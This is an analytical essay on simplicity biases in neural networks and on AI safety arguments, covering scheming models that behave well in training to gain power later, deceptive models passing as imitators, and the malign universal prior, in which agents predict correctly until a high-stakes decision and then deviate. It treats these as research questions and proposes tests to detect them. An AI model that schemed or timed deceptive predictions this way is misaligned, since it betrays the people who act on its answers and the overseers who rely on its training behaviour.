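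None of these experiments measured next-token functions. Some other work is closer because it uses transformers, but it still studies classification. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a study in which transformers had such an extreme simplicity bias on Boolean functions that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the transformers failed to learn. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) cites studies both for and against an implicit simplicity bias in networks, and proposes adding description length explicitly to the training objective. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that ordinary minimization of weight size is already a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity, but a result about the smallest weights that fit the data does not guarantee that training finds them.

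What the result shows also depends on the complexity measure. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity, but Lempel-Ziv compression can hardly shorten it, so a bias towards strings that Lempel-Ziv compresses well is not evidence of a bias towards every short program. Sterkenburg objects to treating this measure as a stand-in for "the" universal simplicity prior. He finds the result interesting as the discovery of one particular inductive bias, and thinks researchers should then identify the kinds of data it suits. That seems right, especially for language models, whose functions are too large to write out as a table and compress. Mingard and colleagues themselves think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training method introduces.

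### Next-token learning on shuffled text

Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) tested next-token learning directly in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*. They made 123 altered versions of a collection of about 200,000 English sentences by reordering the words according to fixed rules. One type of version, for example, shuffled all ten-word sentences in the same way and all eleven-word sentences in another. The rules are reversible, so the entropy of the sentences stays the same, and a perfect predictor would have the same total loss on every version.

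The losses of small transformers and older recurrent networks closely followed the local entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the next word given only the few words before it. With three words of context, the local entropy was 2.92 for the original text, 2.98 for reversed text and 4.60 for fully shuffled sentences. Local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in loss for both kinds of network.

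Someya and colleagues do not discuss program length, but their shuffles illustrate the same point as the scrambled neuroscience papers. A short program can reproduce each shuffle from its random seed, so with unlimited computation, the shortest generator and the shortest predictor for the shuffled text are both only slightly longer than those for English. The networks still predicted the shuffled text much worse than English, so their bias does not match program length in either format.

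In a second experiment, they trained networks on text from 225 random automata, each with 16 to 32 states. The excess loss again rose with local entropy. For a given number of symbols, it was also higher for automata with more states, so generator size did matter for these sources. The results are correlational and measure how well networks learned from limited data, rather than the share of parameter settings that produce each function. They still bear more directly on language models than the experiments with seven binary inputs do.

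### Prequential coding and in-context learning

Another argument for simplicity starts from the loss. Prequential coding encodes each item of data with a model trained only on the items before it. The receiver decodes the first item, trains the same model on it, uses that model to decode the second, and so on. The sender doesn't have to transmit the final model's parameters, because the receiver can compute them.

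For example, suppose a rule predicts a 1 with probability (m + 1)/(t + 2) after seeing m 1s in t symbols. If a coin lands 1 on 900 of 1,000 flips, prequential coding with this rule takes about 474 bits. A code designed in advance for a probability of 0.9 takes 469 bits. The rule needs the five extra bits because it has to learn the coin's bias from the data. A model with more to learn usually predicts poorly for longer, which lengthens the code, so prequential coding penalizes complexity without a separate measure of it.

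Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, apply this to in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Their argument has four steps:

1. The network's weights define a learning procedure T, and its internal activations after reading i examples represent the model that T has fitted to them.
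2. The network's loss on the next example is the number of bits that this fitted model needs to encode it.
3. Adding up the losses over a dataset D gives exactly the prequential code length of D under T.
4. Training on many datasets prevents T from simply memorizing one of them, so minimizing the total loss produces a procedure that fits models which are both accurate and simple.

They tested the last step by training one network in the usual way, on new examples, and a control network to reproduce labels it had already seen in the prompt. The control did as well as the other network after many examples, but worse after only a few. When the task was to fit a curve to 15 noisy points, the control tended to fit complicated curves that followed the noise, while ordinary next-token training gave simpler curves that were closer to the true ones.

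The equality in step 3 follows from the chain rule, so it holds however the network represents its distribution. What counts as simple in step 4 depends on the training tasks. If 90% of the tasks had been cubic curves and 10% straight lines, a network that minimized the loss would start out favouring cubics nine to one, although lines have shorter formulas. The argument therefore supports a preference for models that were common in training, whether or not they have short programs.

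The code length also leaves out K(T), the length of the shortest description of T. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that the code length plus K(T) is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. They argue that training on many datasets keeps T from becoming too specialized, but next-token loss contains no term for K(T). The equality does not guarantee that training succeeds, either. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, GPT-4 (2023) predicted worse than a baseline that used only the frequencies of the answers so far. A small transformer trained on the game did far better.

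Elmoznino and colleagues also rely on the fact that the true generating process compresses the data best. This holds for expected code length, but a fast learner may be unable to achieve that compression, for example when the data is the output of a pseudorandom generator whose seed is unknown. A low prequential code length is evidence that a model predicts well, but it is evidence that the model resembles the true generating process only in favourable cases.

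### From simple functions to simple generators

The common inference about language models can be set out as follows:

1. Random parameter settings compute simple functions far more often than complex ones.
2. Training selects among the functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to their shares of parameter settings.
3. A trained language model therefore computes one of the simplest next-token functions that fit its data.
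4. The simplest next-token function that fits is the one implied by the simplest process that could have generated the data.
5. The model has therefore learned that process, and will follow it on new inputs.

The evidence for the first premise comes from small classifiers, and Pakman and colleagues show that the second can be a poor approximation. But even if both are true for language models, the argument has a gap at step 4, where it switches from the simplicity of a predictor to the simplicity of a generator.

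With unlimited computation, the brute-force wrapper would allow this replacement with little added complexity, but a network can't run the wrapper. If the data are many outputs of a pseudorandom generator with fresh seeds, the first three steps lead to a network that treats the outputs as coin flips, while step 4 implies that the network would learn the generator.

Even where step 4 is harmless, step 5 needs another premise, because a predictor can be simple and accurate without containing the process that produced the data. The predictors that count 1s or continue ellipses are examples.

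Step 4 is safest when a predictor can easily keep track of everything in the generator that affects the future. This is true of a hidden Markov model with few states, and of a source that writes out its random choices before using them. For other sources, the argument requires comparing the next-token functions directly. One can keep the conclusion in step 3, that training tends to find predictors that are simple in the network's own code, without claiming anything about generators. This weaker claim can still explain why a model generalizes well, if one can show which of the competing predictors is simpler for the network.

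### Simplicity arguments about scheming

A scheming model behaves well in training because it has worked out that this will help it gain power later. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compared three kinds of model that would behave equally well in training. The first has the intended goal built in, the second refers to its own knowledge of what its developers want, and the third is a scheming model with an unrelated goal. Almost any long-term goal would give the scheming model a reason to behave well, so its goal could be very simple, and a bias towards short programs might favour this kind of model. A bias towards fast programs would count against it, because it has to do extra strategic reasoning.

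In a 2023 report on scheming, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged that scheming goals have only a small simplicity advantage over the intended goal. A capable model has to represent what its developers want whatever its own goal is, so a model with the intended goal only needs to point to that representation. Picking one concept out of a trillion takes about 40 bits. If both goals are single concepts, a scheming model can hardly save more than 40 bits by having a simpler goal.

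All three candidates in this comparison are functions from the model's inputs to its outputs, and they differ only on inputs outside training. Comparing them doesn't involve replacing a generator with a predictor, so that change of format doesn't affect the argument. The choice of language for describing the programs still matters a great deal. Under a prior that weights programs by exactly 2 to the minus their length, a 40-bit advantage means odds of about a trillion to one. But if translating between two reasonable languages takes 500 bits, a 40-bit advantage in one could be a disadvantage in the other. The relevant description length is the one in the network's own code, and nobody has measured it precisely enough to detect a 40-bit difference.

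The speed argument depends on running time, so a change of language affects it less, at least if the extra reasoning is substantial compared with everything else the model does. By contrast, an argument that a language model will contain a scheming agent because goal-directed people wrote its training text would depend on the swap in step 4. The simplest account of how the text came about may well include agents with goals, but the simplest predictor of the text need not be such an agent.

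### What counting arguments count

Hubinger and Carlsmith also discuss a counting argument that training seems more likely to end with a schemer, because many different goals would lead a model to scheme and few would make it do what its developers intended. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in February 2024 that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalize at all. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the functions that fit the training set are wrong on about half of the other inputs, but the trained networks made far fewer errors on simple targets.

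Hubinger replied that one should count programs or parameter settings instead of functions. Simple functions then receive most of the weight, so counting no longer predicts that networks fail to generalize. This answers the objection well, but it also changes the original argument. One can lengthen a list of goals indefinitely by dividing them more finely, and nothing about the network determines where to stop. A goal's share of parameter settings is definite, but one cannot find it by listing goals.

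The counting argument therefore depends heavily on what one counts, but not on whether one describes the data with a generator or a predictor. Mingard and colleagues' comparison shows that the outcome depends on how fast each scheming function's share falls with complexity, compared with how fast the number of such functions grows. If the shares fall more slowly, complex schemers dominate because there are so many of them, and if the shares fall faster, the simplest candidates dominate, whether or not they scheme. Nobody knows which is true of large language models.

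Scherlis and Belrose hope that estimates of a network's share of random parameter settings could eventually help detect scheming. In one experiment, they compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to fit the same training images but do badly on a held-out set. The second classifier had a smaller share, which is mild evidence that hidden bad behaviour reduces a network's share. But failing on a set of images may require a lot of memorization, while a schemer could behave badly by following a short rule.

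### Myopic imitators

A myopic imitator predicts what a person would do next and outputs that prediction without considering its consequences. Training that favoured such a model over a scheming one would be good for safety. One way to compare the two is to treat a trained network as a short program that calls functions from a world model learned in earlier training. The prior then assigns a weight of 2^(−length) to each program that fits the training data perfectly.

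Under these assumptions, a myopic imitator can be a very short program. The world model already contains a function that predicts human responses, because people are so prominent in the training text. The imitator only has to call this function with the right context and a description of the person. If the world model uses short names for common functions, a function used half as often as another has a name one bit longer. A program 20 bits shorter than its competitor is about a million times as probable.

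By this accounting, myopic imitators usually beat their deceptive competitors. However, the researcher who made the comparison was confident that current networks do not satisfy its assumptions. One of the two best myopic candidates also generalizes terribly in some cases, because it predicts what the training set would contain instead of what a person would do.

The length of the imitator depends on how the world model represents people. The imitator can be a single function call only if the world model represents people with a predictor that takes the context and returns a response. If the world model instead contained a generator of whole human lives, with hidden thoughts and moods, the imitator would have to infer the hidden state from the conversation so far, and the shortest way of doing so might be far too slow. Next-token training makes a predictor more likely because it rewards predicting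 responses from context.

The comparison with a deceptive model depends much less on the format. A deceptive model that passes as an imitator also has to predict human responses, so it needs the same function or one like it. That function adds about the same length to both models, and the deceptive model also has to encode its goal and its strategic reasoning. But if one model predicts the training data less accurately than the other, it has to store corrections for its mistakes, and a few dozen bits of corrections could reverse the ranking.

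## Whether predicting step by step makes the universal prior less malign

A few dozen bits also matter in an older dispute over whether the universal prior is malign. A malign prior gives substantial weight to hypotheses in which agents choose the predictions to influence whoever uses the prior. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior is malign, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument and answers objections.

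The danger arises when someone acts on the predictions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who give a predictor their sensor data and ask what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. If they trust the answer, whoever controls that prediction controls what they do next.

### How agents could get into the prior

The shortest program for some data may take a roundabout route. Xu imagines a version of Python in which a programmer has to type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. A program that prints "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters. Putting the ordinary program in quotation marks and passing it to exec, the command that runs text as code, takes 66, and the detour saves far more on longer programs. In the universal prior, the detour might go through a universe with inhabitants:

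1. A short program runs a simple universe for long enough that intelligent life evolves.
2. Some of the inhabitants realize that programs like the one running them contribute to the universal prior, and that people in other universes may use this prior for important decisions.
3. They work out what data those people will have seen. They write these data, followed by a continuation of their own choosing, in a place from which the program reads its output.
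4. The program therefore predicts the data correctly until the important decision. The honest hypothesis describes the users' own universe and the location of their sensor. If the agents' program is shorter than that, it has more weight, and the agents' continuation largely determines the prediction.

The universal prior ignores running time, so simulating whole civilizations costs nothing.

Xu estimates the length of such a program with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. In the most favourable language, the rules contain about 4 bytes of information. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for choosing which cell to read and how often, and settles on a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with agents. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. An eight-by-eight square has about 10^19 patterns, and nobody knows whether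 any of them leads to intelligent life. Xu replies that the argument needs only one simple universe with interested inhabitants. The honest hypothesis also has to describe a universe that produces intelligent life, so the same difficulty applies to it.

### Whether the agents could find their output channel

Christiano retold the argument as a story in a discussion under a critic's post, *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The critic objected that a program's inhabitants can't discover where its output comes from. For example, a machine with ten internal states that reads one binary symbol from each of three tapes has 80 possible situations, and in each one it might write 0, write 1 or write nothing. That gives 3^80 possible output rules, about 10^38. The inhabitants would observe the same world under all of them, so intelligence doesn't help them guess the right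 one.

Christiano replied that none of these simple rules reads the data from a camera on Earth either. Reading the camera or a signal from the agents would take many more states, so the comparison depends on which addition is shorter. The agents can aim at many rules at once and can make their signal easy to pick out, for example with extremely high-energy events or huge patterns of matter, whereas the people who built the camera weren't trying to make it easy to find. This is a good answer to the claim that the agents can do no better than chance, but it doesn't show how many bits they save. Christiano conceded that the camera benefits from coming earlier in history, when there is less else to read, but considered the effect small.

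The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a different problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The agents live in a computable universe, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They can study people who use an approximation of it. But if that approximation runs the agents' own program, their simulation contains a copy of themselves that always lags behind them, so by the time the copy reaches the output they wanted to control, that output is in their past.

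A commenter answered that influence doesn't require a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government, for example, can guess whom it will trust without simulating it. In response, nostalgebraist pointed out that a small approximation error can completely change a system's behaviour. The agents also need to know which continuation would serve them, which is much harder to guess than whether someone is using the prior.

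A different prior would weaken this objection. Wyeth and Hutter favour agents whose hypotheses have access to a reflective oracle, which lets the hypotheses include agents of the same kind. Simulated agents in such a prior could reason exactly about the prior's users, so correcting one defect of the universal prior might make it easier to attack.

### How many bits the agents save

Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) calls the universe of the people using the prior Predictoria and that of the agents Adversaria. Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, in which both universes have the same laws of physics P and Adversaria runs simulations of Predictoria. The two descriptions have these lengths:

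honest: K(P) + K(start of Predictoria | P) + K(location of the user),

simulated: K(P) + K(start of Adversaria | P) + K(location of the simulation).

The laws of physics cancel. If the starting conditions are equally complex, only the cost of the locations matters.

Wyeth at first rejected the argument because the agents also have to pick out one user among everything in Predictoria. But nothing in the universal prior implies that it runs on a computer or belongs to a thinking being, so its data could come from the inside of a star. The honest hypothesis therefore needs bits to specify that its sensor is near a mind. The agents simulate only decision-makers, so their hypothesis needs fewer bits to specify a location. In the general case, the agents' hypothesis also needs bits to specify Adversaria's physics. Wyeth can't tell whether those extra bits outnumber the ones saved on location, but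 guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

Xu estimates a related saving at roughly 30 to 40 bits. Agents would concentrate on users whose version of the prior favours the agents' universe, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, and on important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Ignoring everything else would let them give their targets 10^9 to 10^12 times as much weight. Christiano's critic objected that a program could apply the same weighting without any agents. But the program would then have to define an important decision, which could easily take more than 40 bits.

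A change of programming language can easily outweigh a saving of this size, but the agents can partly avoid this problem by targeting users whose language suits them. Xu suggests choosing the universal machine at random, using historical details that would take a lot of computation to simulate. If the agents can't predict the machine, they lose most of the benefit of choosing their targets.

The prior does not penalize computation, but the agents could use that computation for other things they value. Xu answers that the amount needed is roughly fixed and there are many universes to influence. Christiano adds that a civilization could make the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which would reduce the weight by less than 7 bits. The critic doubted that rational agents would decide this at random. Agents with opposing aims might also cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that weight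 falls exponentially with complexity, so the simplest universe might dominate, and that the agents could otherwise agree to share the influence.

### A copy that deviates at step t

With unlimited computation, rewriting every hypothesis as a predictor is no defence, because the same fixed-length wrapper can convert both the agents' program and the benign one. If one program is 30 or 40 bits shorter than the other, the conversion could erase that difference or increase it.

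If a program directly specifies a change from correct to malign predictions, it is more complicated than one that stays correct, and the prior penalizes it. Suppose an honest predictor H takes 1,000 bits, and a copy H_t makes the same predictions except that it predicts the opposite symbol at step t. Suppose also that the instruction for this takes 20 bits and that t is near a billion. A standard code that marks its own end writes a number of that size in 38 bits, so H_t takes 1,058 bits. A rounder number can take fewer bits. If 2^30 takes only 12, the copy that deviates there takes 1,032.

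Even added up over every possible t, the copies aren't a serious threat. The weights of the codewords for t sum to at most 1, so all the copies together have at most 2^(−20) of H's weight, about one part in a million. Their share shrinks further with time as more of them turn out to be wrong. A generator that flips the symbol at step t needs the same extra information.

The agents' program doesn't have to contain t, because the agents inside it choose the moment by reasoning. Call this program A, and suppose its universe and output channel together take either 30 bits more than H or 30 bits fewer.

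| Hypothesis | Length | Weight relative to H before step t |
|---|---|---|
| H, honest throughout | 1,000 bits | 1 |
| H_t, with t near a billion | 1,058 bits | About 3 × 10^(−18) |
| A, if its universe and channel cost more | 1,030 bits | About 10^(−9) |
| A, if its universe and channel cost less | 970 bits | About 10^9 |

This is Xu's reply to the objection that malign programs must be more complex. It shows that the deviation itself need not add any complexity. Whether malign programs are more complex then depends on how many bits it takes to specify the universe and the channel.

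Wyeth shows that a program can again have to specify t, the moment of intervention, as part of the address. If the agents run many simulations and intervene in each at a different moment, a program that outputs one of them has to specify which one. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so such moments become rarer as time passes. People who see no intervention should therefore gradually conclude that they aren't in such a simulation. But the complexity of t grows very slowly, so this may take a long time.

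The regret bound doesn't prevent a well-timed error. Suppose A is 10 bits shorter than H, and both predict a billion symbols correctly before A deviates. If these are the only two hypotheses, the mixture gives the true symbol a probability of about 1/1,000 at that step. The mixture loses 10 bits, and A is eliminated. That loss is tiny over a billion symbols and well within the 1,000 bits of extra loss the bound allows, but someone may have acted on the one bad prediction.

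### One program or a new one at every step

A learner that follows only the shortest program that fits the data so far is more exposed to malign agents than the mixture is. If A is one bit shorter than H, the mixture gives A two-thirds of the weight and H one-third, so the true symbol still gets a probability of at least 1/3. The shortest-program learner predicts whatever A predicts. After A makes an error, the learner switches to the shortest program that still fits, which may contain other agents waiting for a later decision.

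Hutter's contrived machine shows that predicting with the shortest program can cause far more mistakes than averaging over programs. Here, the mixture can give the true symbol a probability of 1/2 or less at most 1,000 times, because each such step adds at least one bit to its log loss. This limit doesn't apply to a learner that chooses a new program at each step.

Instead, one could let each new program read the history as input, without requiring it to explain that history. Programs would then gain no weight from past accuracy, whether or not they contained agents, because "print 0" and "print 1" are both a few bits long whatever the history contains. To learn from experience, the learner has to judge a program by its earlier predictions as well as its length. But the hypotheses are then predictors for the whole sequence again, and agents can gain weight by predicting correctly until an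 important prediction comes up.

### Time limits and speed priors

A strict time limit for each prediction changes the comparison much more. No program limited to, say, 10^15 operations per prediction can simulate a universe until civilizations appear in it. The agents' universe then has a short generator but no obvious fast predictor. As a commenter on Wyeth's post points out, the same limit also rules out a benign hypothesis that simulates our own universe. The remaining programs are approximations, like most scientific models.

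Another commenter proposed giving equal weight to all programs up to a certain length that finish within a fixed time. The resulting predictor has a regret bound like the universal prior's, but only relative to efficient programs. A critic replied that a search over so many programs might find an efficient learner with its own prior and goals. Such a learner could predict well enough to stay within the bound and make its errors when they would help it most.

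The proposal's defender thought that a general learner would almost never be the shortest way to implement a good predictor. The critic disagreed, because describing a complicated world can take more bits than describing a learner that works it out from data. But a learner that starts with less knowledge also predicts worse at first, and prequential coding shows that these early errors offset much of what it saves in description length. Neither point determines whether the learner would have goals.

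Speed priors are a softer alternative to a strict limit, which excludes slow programs permanently. In the version Xu describes, a program's penalty is its length plus the logarithm of its running time, so running a thousand times as long adds only about 10 bits. Suppose one program simulates the universe in 10^120 steps and another of the same length makes approximate predictions in 10^20. The slow program's penalty is about 332 bits larger. If the approximation loses an extra 0.001 bits per symbol, the slow program overtakes it after about 332,000 symbols, so the logarithmic penalty only delays slow programs.

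The time penalty might still change the ranking of two slow programs. Agents who simulate other universes need more time than the honest hypothesis, which simulates only one. If they need 10^30 times as long, their penalty is about 100 bits larger, which exceeds the 30 to 40 bits they might save by choosing their targets. Xu thinks that a speed prior might reduce the agents' influence for this kind of reason, but that very fast agents could still dominate.

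According to nostalgebraist, agents in a slow universe face a dilemma. They can influence the universal prior, which nobody can use, but not the methods people use in practice, because those favour fast programs.

Xu reports Evan Hubinger's counterargument that a fast way to solve a problem may be to search for a second program and then run it. Making sure that the second program is also fast could take more time than it saves, so a prior that penalizes total running time may accept a slower one. That program could use the extra time to pursue its own aims. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post makes the related point that a predictor that used its computation perfectly would leave no room for a better algorithm inside it, but no practical predictor is that efficient. These arguments show only how a speed prior could be malign.

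### Predictors that reason about simulators

A predictor may not need to run the agents' universe. David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines people deciding whether to fight an alien civilization or accept its demands. They ask an honest, superintelligent Oracle which choice their president will approve of in ten years. The Oracle expects humanity to win the war. But it also reasons that simulations of such moments take little compute and that there may be millions of them for every real one, so it is probably in a simulation.

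The Oracle's prediction then depends on why anyone would run these simulations. Perhaps the simulators want to influence Oracles in the real world, and share the aliens' values more often than humanity's. If so, they would show the president approving of a concession and regretting a war. The Oracle therefore expects to observe approval after a concession and honestly predicts it, and the people follow its advice.

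This version needs no special assumptions about short programs or output channels. A time limit prevents the Oracle from running the simulators' universe, but not from reasoning in general terms about what they probably want. If their aims depend on details that only a full simulation would reveal, a fast predictor has to treat those aims as noise. The simulators can influence it only if some tendency is common enough among them that the predictor can work it out by reasoning. Matolcsi suggests one such tendency, which is that simulators would like people to give power to an AI that works out the simulators' values and serves them, whatever those values are.

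Several commenters objected that the simulators could want anything, so the hypothesis makes no particular prediction. Matolcsi agreed that the Oracle's conclusions about the simulators' values are speculative, but expected a superintelligent AI with enough computation to learn something about them. That would be enough to shift a prediction, but a small shift would matter only if the decision was close or the predictor was very confident it was in a simulation.

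Matolcsi's own remedy is to weigh the stakes of each decision as well as its probability. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for every real one, but the real one affects 10^20 times as much. The real case has a probability of about one in a million but accounts for nearly all of the expected value, so people should act as if their decision were real. This corrects how they use the predictions and works equally well for generators and predictors.

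A reviewer of Xu's post thinks the problem extends to speed priors and neural networks. On this view, a predictor is at risk if it favours simple explanations, forms hypotheses directly about its own observations, and reasons well enough to estimate what simulators would do. Another commenter replies that people are still too unsure of such reasoning to act on it, and that an AI could be designed to stop when its motives conflict. The reviewer doubts this would work, because an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never act, and the simulation hypothesis could overcome any fixed threshold by seeming overwhelmingly likely.

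### Evidence about trained networks

Sterkenburg notes that researchers regularly invoke Solomonoff induction when trying to explain deep learning. But a trained network learns from a dataset, whereas Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that Solomonoff induction predicts the continuation of a single sequence and has no training stage. Young adds one by mixing many universal priors and reweighting them after each training sequence. The mixture is itself an ordinary universal prior, and its average excess loss goes to zero as the dataset grows.

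Even this ideal form of training leaves some weight on every universal machine, whatever the data. It makes errors rare on average but doesn't remove a hypothesis that has made no errors yet.

Christiano argues in *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks need more data and generalize in ways people wouldn't endorse. According to Xu, Christiano applies roughly the malign-prior argument to networks as well. The conclusion might be true, but the original argument's premises don't support it, because a network has limited computation per token and training doesn't search through every short program. A harmful algorithm inside a network would have to be one that training can find and that helps reduce the loss. The existence of a simple universe full of agents isn't directly relevant to either condition.

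Evidence about networks therefore has to come from testing them. Average loss is a poor test, since a single disastrous prediction in a billion may add only 10 bits to the total loss. A better test would compare a model's accuracy on questions that affect an important decision with its accuracy on similar questions that affect nothing. If the errors on the important questions consistently favoured one outcome, that would be a warning sign.

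Researchers could also keep the question the same and vary only the information in the prompt about who will use the answer, or about whether the model might be in a simulation. A change in the prediction would show that it depends on this information, although the model might only be imitating people who write about simulations. Researchers could then alter the model's internal representation of the user or simulator, much as Balcells and colleagues altered belief states, and check whether the prediction changes as expected.

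A third experiment could measure how strongly a network's inductive bias favours honest predictors over deviating ones. Researchers could build a task in which an honest rule and a rule that deviates under a rare condition both fit all the training data, then vary how complicated the condition is and how much computation it takes to check. They would measure the share of training runs that end with the deviating rule. Matolcsi doesn't expect ordinary training to produce an AI like the Oracle, and thinks the argument probably has little practical importance in the near future.
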